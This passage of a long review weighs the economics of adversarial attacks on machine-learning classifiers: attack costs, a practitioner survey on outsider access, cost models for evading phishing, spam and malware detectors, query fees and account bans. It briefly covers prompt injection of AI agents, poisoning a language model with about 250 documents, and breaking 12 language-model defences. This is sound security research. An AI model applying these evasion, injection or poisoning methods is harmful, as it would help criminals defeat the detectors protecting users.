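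The 57% is less impressive than it sounds because "cost" could mean almost anything. Apruzzese and colleagues explained in a talk that attack papers usually measured queries and defence papers measured lost performance. Only three papers gave a figure in dollars. One priced the projectors its attack used to fool object detectors with light, and some of the projectors cost a few hundred dollars. The other two priced their queries at a few dollars. None of the 88 papers measured human effort.

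The share of papers that measured any cost rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in 2020 and 2021. These figures cover only security conferences. Much of the work on adversarial examples appears at machine-learning conferences, where authors have less reason to think about criminals' budgets, so the share for the whole field could well be lower.

### From cost to a decision

Apruzzese and colleagues propose that researchers assess an attack in three steps, each of which combines two ratings of high or low.

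1. The attacker's benefit and cost determine how likely the attack is. A cheap attack with a high benefit is very likely, and an expensive one with a low benefit is unlikely. The other two combinations count as likely.
2. The likelihood and the damage determine the risk, which is high if both are high, low if both are low, and mild otherwise.
3. The risk and the cost of a defence determine whether to build it. The answer is yes for a high risk and a cheap defence, no for a low risk and an expensive one, and maybe in between.

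Blurring the logo on a phishing page takes a minute and can lead to a valuable login, so attackers are very likely to do it. If the damage would also be high, the risk is high, and a company that can cheaply train its text recognition on blurred logos should do so.

A gradient attack on the same detector has the same benefit but a higher cost, so it is rated only "likely". That still seems too high, because a phisher who can blur a logo has no reason to use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that a sophisticated attack isn't very realistic when a simpler one achieves the same goal. But the three steps evaluate each attack separately, so they don't account for the simpler alternative.

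Another problem with the damage rating is that the person who decides on a defence may not be the one who suffers the damage. The paper gives the example of a criminal who gets past a malware detector, locks a customer's files and demands a ransom. If the customer pays, the criminal gains exactly what the customer loses, while the company that made the detector loses very little because its contract usually protects it. If the customer refuses, the criminal has wasted some time and the customer has a broken system. The detector company may even earn money helping with the repair. A defence that is well worth its price to the customer may therefore not be worth building for the company.

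A reviewer asked whether human effort matters when the attacker is a government. Apruzzese and colleagues answered that reporting human effort makes little sense if the attacker has unlimited resources, but that a paper should state this assumption. They added that even governments have limited resources.

### Measuring human effort

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest measuring effort by estimating how long the attack's code took to write. Programmers usually keep code in a system such as Git, which records the date of every saved change, and software can estimate working time from these records. They call the method imperfect.

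The code for the Kaspersky pair's final disguise was short, but most of their effort in the contest went into ideas that failed and into working out what the detectors were reacting to. A history of saved changes would miss much of that work. Like the contest's log, it also wouldn't show whether anyone was working between two entries. Outsiders often couldn't check an estimate of effort against the code either, because only 51% of the 88 papers released theirs.

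Another problem is that researchers do far more work than an attacker needs to. The experiments in *Label Poisoning Is All You Need* (2023), on attacks that change only the labels of training examples, took about 2,595 GPU-hours. An attacker using the method once would need about 50 minutes of computation, 10 to train one helper model and 40 to compute the false labels. The attacker would probably also need much less human effort, because they don't have to run comparisons or write a paper. But the attacker avoids the work of developing the method only because researchers have already done it.

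Skill is the hardest part of an attack to price. The two Kaspersky winners drew on years of experience with phishing pages, which their 42 days don't include. When a reviewer asked whether attackers with different degrees of expertise need different threat models, Apruzzese and colleagues said no, arguing that nobody can measure such knowledge and that a threat model should assume an expert. That assumption is sensible for a defender who wants to be safe, but it fits less well with the aim of measuring cost, because a day of an expert's time costs more than a beginner's and most criminals can't hire an expert at all.

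### Papers since 2023

Some later papers count more than queries. *Label Poisoning Is All You Need* gives a separate figure for the attacker's computation. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023) measures effort by the number of lines drawn by hand with a marker. Nine lines were enough to control what an object detector reported in more than 80% of cases, and a user study confirmed that people could copy the lines precisely enough. This count leaves out the work of computing where the lines should go.

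A more careful calculation comes from *S1-Evo* (2026), on an attack in which a language model writes changes to the inputs of a decision-making model. The researchers count tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and that companies usually charge for. They separate the tokens that the attacker spends once, on building a library of experience, from those needed for each new target:

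cost per target = tokens per target + (tokens for the library ÷ number of targets)

On average, an attack took 687 tokens per target, or 1,091 with a share of the library included. The rival method that used the fewest tokens took 1,195 and needed no library. The four libraries averaged about 85,000 tokens, so an attacker with fewer than roughly 170 targets would use fewer tokens per attempt with the rival. But the rival succeeded 28% of the time, against 72% for the new method, so it used far more tokens per success at the scale the researchers tested. Reeves's seven days could be spread over targets in the same way if anyone knew how many pages a phisher would reuse his method on. The token counts also leave out the work of the people who designed the attack.

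*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) centers on human time. It models how a novice's chance of succeeding at a harmful project rises with the time spent on it, and how much time novices are willing to spend. This is close to what Apruzzese and colleagues asked for, although they had classifiers in mind, not chatbots.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) contains a simple cost-benefit model for deciding whether an attack-resistant model is worth using, with values for different kinds of attack and levels of attacker knowledge. In one example, an attacker wants to change a patient's diagnosis. Secretly altering a medical scan to fool a model takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's record, so a model that resists altered scans would be a poor investment. The three steps lack this comparison with a simpler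 alternative. In *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to a company's own models, the owner rates the impact of each attack on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Such ratings are quick to collect, but two people may mean different things by "high".

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues to argue that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical, and that most defences against them take a lot of resources for little benefit. This applies the cost argument, but it is risky if it rests only on the lack of known cases.

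Many papers have kept the old units. *CaFA* (2025) presents a "cost-aware" attack on models that classify rows of data, but it measures cost by how many values the attacker changes and by how much, and reports running time separately. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, and assumes that such attackers would follow much the same procedure with random guesses in place of the gradient. That keeps the attack easy to analyse, but the contest entrants who succeeded without gradients worked quite differently, by looking for a disguise that suited web pages. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) still criticises evasion research for giving too little attention to realistic threat models.

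The nearest successor to the contest is the attack in *Raze to the Ground* (2023), which Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues tested on phishing detectors from the research literature. They designed 14 ways to change a page's HTML without changing how it looks or works, and wrote a program that tries combinations and keeps the changes that lower the detector's score. Thirty queries were enough to defeat the detectors. As in the contest, this number leaves out the time experts spent studying what the detectors measure and designing the changes. The program also needs the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which the phishers who faced the commercial detector in 2022 could never see.

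## What access outsiders have: a survey of 271 practitioners

The company that runs a detector determines whether attackers can query it or see its score, and few companies publish this information. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, therefore asked people who build AI systems what outsiders can access, and compared the answers with what published attacks assume.

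### Participants and questions

The researchers recruited participants from 21 April to 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and online groups for people who work with AI. They didn't pay anyone. They also didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question. About half had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and more than a quarter at companies with over 1,000.

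The most important questions were about four parts of a system: the training data, the model's weights, the inputs it receives in use, and its outputs. Participants said whether each part was accessible to third parties, under access control, or inaccessible to outsiders. Grosse and colleagues then combined the answers according to the access each type of attack needs.

They covered six types of attack: evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model stealing (copying a model without the owner's consent) and two attacks on privacy. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn a sensitive property of the training data from the weights.

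| Attack | What outsiders must be able to reach | Participants whose system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with gradient access | Weights and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without the weights | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Weights | 4.8% |

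Each of the six types of attack was therefore possible against at least one participant's system, but those that need the training data or the weights were rarely possible. 7.7% of participants said that outsiders could access the model itself, and 49.1% said that outsiders could see its outputs. These percentages are probably a little low because they include people who skipped a question.

The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, was to let outsiders send inputs and see the results. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them send inputs without seeing any output. Companies whose staff knew more about security were not significantly more restrictive. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model may matter more, which is plausible because a company that sells predictions has to let its customers see them.

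### How many queries, and how much data

The other main finding is that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. The next table compares the number of queries participants said a third party could make with the number published attacks need.

| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
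|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues note that the attacks in most of the evasion papers need 100 to 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of participants reported. This comparison overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works against every system that allows more than 1,000, which is 24.1% of the sample. Getting the same attack below 100 queries would raise its reach to at most 44.4%.

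The table also makes the research look more realistic than it is. According to the slides for Grosse and colleagues' conference talk (2024), the evasion papers count queries per attacked input, while the survey asked how many queries a third party could make during the whole time the model was available. An attacker who needs 500 queries for each of ten phishing pages needs 5,000 in total.

The lowest figures also deserve some suspicion. The printed questionnaire's lowest option is "fewer than ten", not "none", so the 36.5% may include people who allow a few queries. Fewer than 100 queries also seems oddly low for a product's whole life, and some participants may have been thinking of a single user.

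For training data, the researchers used an earlier survey by Cinà, Grosse and others, which found that 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered 10% to 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Few participants took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it. Most took either less or much more. But the printed answer options jump from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", so someone with 20% had no matching option, and the 10% to 30% range may look rarer than it is.

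The share of training data that is public is only an upper limit on what an attacker controls. A company might take all its training data from the web, but no single attacker can edit more than a small part of it. An attack found to compromise a large language model with about 250 documents therefore matters more in practice than one that needs a tenth of the training data.

Attackers may not need access to the company's data. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained, meaning they adapted it by training it further. A backdoor in the original model could survive fine-tuning.

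### Limits of the survey

Grosse and colleagues estimate the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which assumes a random sample. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, who described their own systems from memory. Those with several projects chose one to describe, and the questionnaire suggested picking a favourite. The results also weight all systems equally, although attackers are probably much more interested in a model with millions of users than in a start-up's prototype.

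The definition of an outsider is a bigger problem, because the paper groups a company's clients with the company rather than with the public. A phisher who subscribes to a security product to test pages against it is a client, so a system that counts as closed in the survey may be open to anyone who pays for an account. Participants could also report only the access routes they knew about.

The survey also closed seven months after ChatGPT's release, before most companies had built products on language models. Attackers can reach an AI agent without querying the model, by planting instructions in what it reads, as in the Microsoft red team's email example. A question about how many queries a third party can make would miss these attacks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* counts 17 papers on attacks through retrieved documents, 20 on attacks through what the agent observes around it, such as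 web pages, and 24 on attacks through tool responses.

### Can most companies do without a robust model?

If few outsiders can reach a model's weights, a company may not need a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily fool. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Edward Raff and two co-authors, argues that most companies don't need one, because robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

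Suppose a normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. Out of 10,000 inputs, it gets 495 ordinary ones and all 100 attacks wrong, for a total of 595 errors. If all errors are equally bad, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate on the same inputs to do as well.

If the robust model is only 85% accurate, on attacks as well as ordinary inputs, it gets 1,485 ordinary inputs wrong and 15 attacks succeed. It stops 85 attacks but makes 990 extra mistakes on ordinary inputs, so it is worth using only if a successful attack costs the company at least about 12 times as much as an ordinary mistake. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the ratio rises to nearly 1,200. These figures leave out training, which Raff and his co-authors say can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model.

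Of the combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge they rated, they consider only evasion with limited or zero knowledge a realistic reason to build a robust model. Attackers with perfect knowledge probably have easier ways to do harm, as with the altered medical scan.

They also examined eight attacks that other people had presented as real-world cases, and mostly found a cheaper remedy or no need for one:

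- **Translation:** Researchers copied a commercial translation service for one pair of languages. Such services cover more than 100 languages, so copying everything would take over 5,000 such attacks, and a rival might as well build its own system.
- **Tax fraud:** Criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. Raff and his co-authors recommend fingerprints or registration in person, not a better face-recognition model.
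- **Face recognition:** A printed patch on a hat can stop a system from recognising the wearer, but it also shows any human guard that the person has something to hide.
- **Antivirus software:** Someone worked out which pieces of text a product called Cylance associated with harmless programs, and malicious files containing that text got through. Here a robust model was one of the few workable defences, because anyone could install the product at home and take it apart.

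Raff and his co-authors make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close the easier routes.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the share of inputs that are attacks, which nobody knows for most systems. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and two of them look weaker now. The researchers call poisoning unrealistic partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better elsewhere, but an attack may need only 250 documents. They also doubt that stealing a model is worthwhile, because the copy is never better than the original. But a slightly worse copy can evidently be worth having, since in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China concluded that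 much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

### The case for assuming the worst

The opposite view comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the second as the requirement that the enemy can steal the system "without causing trouble". Only the key has to stay secret, and under the third rule it must be easy to change. Claude Shannon later stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system". If an army depends on a secret design, it has to replace all its equipment when the design leaks, whereas it can replace a leaked key in minutes.

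Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. For example, a defence may add fresh random numbers on each run. Adding the same secret numbers to every output isn't good enough, because an attacker who can predict the normal output can subtract it to find the secret. A model's weights are a poor secret by both criteria, because replacing them means retraining and attackers can learn a good deal about a model from its answers.

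Models also tend not to stay secret. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a model nobody outside can inspect today may become available later. Thieves can take the weights, or the company can publish them. Many companies now start from weights that are already public. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies that use Chinese models with public weights. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and one of them powers its assistant for guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anyone can download the original Qwen models and compute gradients on them. An attack developed this way may fail on Airbnb's version, but the attacker starts with far more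 knowledge than an answer of "not accessible" in the 2023 survey would suggest.

Perhaps the best argument for generous assumptions is that attackers adapt. A new defence often stops existing attacks only because nobody designed them to beat it. Some defences make a model's gradients useless without making the model any harder to fool. Standard gradient attacks fail against them, but an attacker who knows about the trick can compute gradients on a substitute model instead. Carlini and colleagues therefore see no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who don't know it exists. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) later supported this view by breaking 12 defences for language models, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates.

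Nasr and colleagues extend the argument to computing power. They assume attackers have plenty of it, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break within 24 hours does not provide the real security that ciphers do.

The analogy with ciphers is imperfect, though, because cryptographers have ciphers that meet Kerckhoffs' principle, so they can insist on it. Nobody has a large model that withstands every attacker with perfect knowledge, so all large models fail this standard, and a company still has to use one of them. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" (2025)* points out that the principle warns against relying on secrecy as the main protection, not against using it as one measure among several. A company can therefore reasonably hide its detector's scores, as long as it doesn't depend on them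 staying secret.

### Choosing the assumptions

Researchers who propose a new defence should assume a worst-case attacker, because they are making a claim about all attackers, including those who will read the paper. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights or install the model on customers' computers should do the same, because attackers will then have gradient access and the developer can't take the weights back.

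Worst-case tests are useful even where nobody wants to attack. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. This is a good reason to attack a self-driving car's vision system in the laboratory, even though few criminals would profit from causing a crash.

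A company with a limited security budget needs realistic assumptions about attackers. If its spam filter fails against an attacker with perfect knowledge, every competing filter probably does too, so the result doesn't help the company decide whether to retrain the model or make accounts harder to get. To decide, it needs to know how attackers get in now and how much money, time and effort each route takes. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted threat models to include this information. Regulators need similar information. The EU's AI Act names poisoning and evasion but requires measures against them only "where appropriate", and Grosse and colleagues found that the access these attacks need varies widely between systems.

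Realistic assumptions go out of date, sometimes overnight. A limit on queries is a setting, and Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on settings that someone can change. A company can partly protect itself by attacking its own model twice, once with only queries and once with access to the weights. If the model resists the first attack but not the second, its security depends on keeping the weights secret, and the company should spend money guarding them.

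## Putting a price on evading a classifier

A company may know which outsiders can reach its model without knowing how they will attack it. A perturbation budget implies that they will look for a change too small to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) searched for a real product or service that someone could attack only in this way, but found no compelling example.

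Most of the attackers they considered can make visible changes. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because people watching for free will put up with the poorer picture. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. A change that is hard to notice may work for longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who can't manage one will settle for a more obvious one.

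Gilmer and his co-authors found well over fifty papers on defences that used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives an ordinary input and may alter it by at most ε. These papers only occasionally mentioned a real-world example. Perhaps the most common was a stop sign that someone subtly alters so that a self-driving car misreads it. Making such a sign takes expertise, and it may not fool the car. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars already have to cope with missing signs, because signs also blow over in the wind.

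Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes most of the pixels, so the distance is large.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good reasons unrelated to security for studying tiny changes to inputs. They also don't refute the argument that a model that fails against tiny changes will probably fail against larger ones. But making a model resistant to tiny changes usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and does little to protect a company whose attackers are knocking over signs instead of subtly altering them.

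### A price for each change

Some older research on spam had started from the attacker's costs. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modelled a spam filter and a spammer as players in a game, in which the spammer pays to change each feature of a message (a feature is one of the measurements that the filter uses). Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used a linear cost function:

cost(x, x′) = a₁|x₁ − x′₁| + a₂|x₂ − x′₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − x′ₙ|

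Here x is the message the spammer wants to send, x′ is the altered version, and a₁ to aₙ are the prices of changing each feature by one unit. The spammer looks for the cheapest x′ that gets past the classifier.

In the toy spam filter with the weights 2, −1 and 3, the spammer had to lower a score of 0.8 to 0.5. Suppose it costs $2 to reduce the talk of money by 0.1, $5 to increase the share of familiar words by 0.1, and $6 to reduce the links by 0.1. Changing all three features by 0.05 is enough and costs $6.50. Reducing the links alone takes a change of 0.1 and costs $6. Reducing the talk of money alone takes a change of 0.15 but costs only $3. The cheapest of these three attacks makes the largest change to any one feature, and a perturbation budget of 0.1 would rule it out.

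### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a public collection of 11,055 websites, including 4,898 phishing sites. The collection describes each site by 30 features, each scored −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). The researchers assumed that phishers only remove suspicious signs, so values can only go up, and set a price for each increase.

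| Kind of feature | Examples | Price from −1 to 0, or 0 to +1 | Price from −1 to +1 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Where links point, security certificate | 1 | 2 | Hours to days |
| Partly tied to the domain | Length of registration, listing in Google | 3 | 6 | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, visitor traffic | 4 | 8 | Weeks to months |

One unit stands for a change a phisher can make within a day, and four units for something that takes several weeks to build, such as a reputation.

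The minimal evasion cost of a page is the lowest total price of the changes that stop the detector from recognising it as phishing. The researchers calculated it with uniform-cost search. The program keeps a list of altered versions of the page and repeatedly tests the cheapest untested one. If the detector still catches that version, the program adds every version that is one change away from it to the list. The first version that gets through is the cheapest that can, because the program has already tried everything that costs less.

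For example, a made-up detector scores a page as 3 × links + 2 × certificate + 2 × domain age and lets it through if the score is above 0. A phishing page with suspicious links (−1), a neutral certificate (0) and a suspiciously new domain (−1) starts with a score of −5.

| Total price | Changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −5 |
| 1 | Certificate from 0 to +1 | −3 |
| 1 | Links from −1 to 0 | −2 |
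| 2 | Certificate from 0 to +1, links from −1 to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Links from −1 to +1 | 1 |

The last version gets past the classifier, so the minimal evasion cost is 2. The phisher doesn't need to change the domain's age, which would cost 8 and, on its own, raise the score only to −1.

Allagan and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier, which were 93% to 97% accurate, and ran the search on 300 phishing pages that all four had caught. The search found a way to get every page through, at a median cost of 2 for each classifier. The more accurate classifiers were hardly any harder to fool. Three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the changes. For one classifier, these were where the links point, the certificate, and where the page's form sends its data.

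The researchers then trained the classifiers on eight features, most of them expensive to change. The median cost of evasion was still 2, because one of the eight was the certificate, which a phisher can get free within a day. The result changed only when they also assumed that phishers could never make an infrastructure feature look fully legitimate. Three classifiers then caught 17% to 19% of the pages, whatever the phisher did within the budget of 18 units. The fourth, a linear classifier, still caught none. Using only eight features also lowered accuracy on ordinary data to 87–90%.

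The paper explains the similar costs with a theorem. If at least half of the pages that a classifier catches can get through with a single change at the lowest cost, the median cost can't be higher than that, however sophisticated the classifier is. The theorem is true almost by definition, and it doesn't explain the main result, because with all 30 features only 31% of pages could get through for one unit. In the experiments, blocking low-cost changes helped more than choosing a better classifier, which is a more useful finding.

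### Who sets the prices?

The researchers chose the prices themselves, and the median cost depends directly on them, so a median of 2 means little without the price list. Doubling the prices of surface features raised the median from 2 to 4, and quadrupling them raised it to 8. The same three features remained the most common targets, though. Halving or doubling the other prices didn't change the median, and neither did changing every price at random by up to 20%.

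A 20% error is small for prices this rough, though. Installing a free certificate may take a few minutes, but a step up in certificate quality costs the same as any other change that takes up to a day. A change that takes months costs only eight times as much as one that takes a day. Adding up the prices is also questionable for features that improve with time, because a phisher can wait for a domain to age while also waiting for Google to list it.

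Waiting for a domain to age also takes almost no work. Half of the domains in the phishing emails that Boulila and colleagues studied were at least 24 days old, so at least some attackers plan ahead. The stricter price list assumes attackers can't get an established domain, which probably makes the detectors look safer than they are.

Another omission is the cost of getting verdicts from the detector. The search tests as many versions as it needs and learns the verdict on each one for free. A simpler search limited to 50 queries did only slightly worse, but the phishers who faced the commercial detector in 2022 couldn't easily get even one verdict. The collection of websites also dates from 2015 and doesn't record what a page looks like, which is the main thing the commercial detector examined.

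Another weakness of the linear cost function is that it assigns the same cost to raising a feature as to lowering it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that removing a digital signature from a malicious program is easy, while adding one from Microsoft is very hard. Their method lets a detector's builders rate the cost of raising each feature separately from the cost of lowering it, for example as negligible, low, medium or high. These ratings determine how far an attacker could move each feature in each direction.

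They used the ratings to train ensembles of decision trees, which are common in security products. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, such as whether a link redirects more than three times. Normal training picks the threshold that best separates spam from genuine messages. For each candidate threshold, the new method finds the examples an attacker could afford to move across it and assumes they end up on whichever side is worse for the detector. It then picks the threshold that works best under that assumption.

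In a test on links posted by Twitter spammers, the best of 19 models was 10.6 times as hard to evade as a normally trained one, measured by the researchers' own cost ratings rather than in dollars. Allowing for a stronger attacker generally lowered accuracy and didn't always make the model harder to evade, so Chen and colleagues had to find the right balance by trial and error.

### Cheap changes to real phishing pages

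Prices for features assume that the phisher knows which features matter and can change them as planned. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested what happens when a phisher has to guess. Its phisher can't query the detector and has only a rough idea of what such detectors measure, perhaps from reading research papers.

The phisher can shorten a suspiciously long web address with a free link-shortening service, which cut one example in the paper from 52 characters to 14. The phisher can also add invisible links to the page's code. Many links on a phishing page lead to the real company's website, so the phisher offsets them with links to non-existent pages on the phishing site. Either change takes about a dozen lines of simple code and no queries.

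The researchers trained 18 detectors, one for each combination of two collections of pages, three kinds of classifier and three sets of features. They repeated every experiment 50 times, each time altering 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught. They summarise the cheap changes as reducing detection by 3% to 10%, but the results varied a lot.

One of the strongest detectors showed no clear loss, since chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 22% of the time. On the other collection of pages, a simple linear classifier fell from catching 86% of the pages to 36%. The two stronger classifiers fell from nearly 95% to about 80%, so a dozen lines of code raised the number of pages that got through from about 5 in 100 to 20 in 100.

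Sometimes the changes made pages easier to detect. One detector that looked only at web addresses caught 56% of the original pages and about 84% of the altered ones. The phisher can't tell in advance whether a change will help, but the changes are so cheap that they don't need to work every time.

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan also ranked more powerful attacks by how affordable they are. An attacker who knows exactly how the detector calculates its features can make better changes to the page, but has to spend time or queries finding out. In the two least affordable attacks, the attacker breaks into the detector and alters the features directly. The less affordable an attack was, the more effective it was. The ranking doesn't show how much more each attack costs. An attacker with write access to the detector could also presumably change its verdict directly. The researchers invite others to find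 ways to measure human effort, which none of these prices directly includes.

### Adding computing time

Another way to extend a perturbation budget is to add the time that an attack takes to compute. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, define the budget that an attack uses as

B(p, θ, x) = ℓp(x) + θ × T(x)

where ℓp(x) is the size of the change, p is the way of measuring that size, T(x) is the computing time, and θ (theta) is how much the attacker cares about time. With θ = 0, this is the usual perturbation budget.

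Suppose one attack needs a change of 0.10 and takes 0.5 seconds, while another needs a change of 0.20 but takes 0.1 seconds. With θ = 0, the slow attack is better, with a total of 0.10 against 0.20. With θ = 1, the fast attack is better, with a total of 0.30 against 0.60. The two attacks tie at θ = 0.25.

To see how often this happens in practice, the researchers split well-known gradient attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. No single attack was best at every budget. The researchers then ranked the attacks on a set of handwritten digits for values of θ from 0 to 2.

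The effect of time on the ranking depended on how the size of a change was measured. When size meant the number of pixels changed, giving any weight to time rearranged the ranking considerably. When it meant the straight-line distance between the two images, the ranking shifted gradually as θ rose. When it meant the largest change to any one pixel, the ranking hardly changed.

The formula also adds a distance to a time, so θ has to act as an exchange rate between them, and there is no obvious way to find a real attacker's rate. The result depends on the hardware too. Sheatsley and colleagues used a machine with four powerful GPUs, and a slower machine would raise the result for every attack.

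The time an attack takes hardly affects its cost in dollars. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for a GPU, a second of computing costs about $0.0006. The researchers include time mainly because some attackers have to act at once, and an attack that takes days is useless against a system that works in real time. But all of their attackers have perfect knowledge of the model, and the formula doesn't include the time needed to get it.

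### Query fees and blocked accounts

Attackers without a model's weights have to send it queries, and many companies charge for them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) uses these fees to price attacks on image classifiers. It studies defences that record past queries and check whether a new one looks too similar to an old one, since an attacker who is testing small changes has to send many similar images. Some of these defences reject the similar query and others ban the account. The paper's attack uses the rejections to work out how different the images have to be to get through.

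Clarifai, Google and Microsoft typically charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. One attack on a classifier of small images needed about 900 queries without a defence and about 1,500 with one, so the defence added less than $1 to the attacker's bill. In the hardest case, where the attacker sees only the model's final answer and wants a particular wrong answer about a larger photograph, the defence added about $18. Older attacks that don't adapt to the defence would cost more than $100 for a typical budget of 100,000 queries, and would usually fail.

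These figures leave out failed attempts, because the researchers averaged the number of queries over successful attacks only. In the hardest case against one defence, the attack averaged about 27,600 queries when it succeeded, but it succeeded on only half of the photographs. If every failure used all 100,000 queries, the attacker would send about 127,600 queries and pay roughly $130 to $190 per success. That is still cheap for a valuable target, but it would put off anyone who makes a few cents per image.

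When a company bans accounts, query fees matter much less than the price of new accounts. Feng and colleagues also tested six standard attacks on a defence that bans an account once its queries look too similar. The attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average. The attack that used 21 accounts sent about 1,060 queries, which would cost less than $2 in fees, while the accounts would cost $105 if each cost $5. If each account needed a verified identity, the attack might be impractical. The researchers regard fake accounts as cheap. This is reasonable for a service that asks only for an email address, but less so for a company that checks its customers or a network like Facebook that looks for fake accounts.

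Query fees also exist only where a company sells predictions. A phishing detector inside a security product has no per-query fee, and many of the companies in Grosse and colleagues' survey don't let outsiders send any queries. Fees are therefore a good estimate of the cost of attacking a commercial image classifier, but a poor one for most spam filters or malware detectors.

### When it pays to attack or defend

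Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, put the costs of both sides into one model. Each side has start-up costs, a cost for every input and a reward. Once the attacker has paid the start-up costs, another attempt is worthwhile if

success rate > (cost per attempt + penalty for failure) ÷ (gain from success + penalty for failure)

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $50. Without a penalty, the attack pays if more than 2% of attempts succeed. If every failure also costs the attacker a $10 account, more than 18% have to succeed. With that penalty in place, a defence that raised the cost of an attempt to $11 would bring the threshold to 35%, even if it didn't make the model more accurate. The researchers expect the penalty to be close to zero in practice because these crimes mostly go unpunished, so they conclude that attackers will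 almost always attack. That seems too pessimistic for systems that ban accounts.

On the defender's side, a robust model is worth using only if the share of inputs that are attacks is greater than

Δacc ÷ (Δacc + Δrob)

where Δacc is the accuracy that the robust model loses on ordinary inputs and Δrob is the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. For one well-known image classifier, whose robust version was 87.3% accurate on ordinary images instead of 95.2%, the threshold was about 17%. For another it was about 10%. Few systems face anything like that share of attacks, so Samsinger and colleagues would often choose the ordinary model even if they knew that the attacker would attack at every opportunity.

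As in the calculation by Raff and his co-authors, the answer changes if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. If an attack does ten times the harm, the 17% threshold drops to about 2%, and if it does a hundred times the harm, to about 0.2%.

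## Buying control of training data for $60

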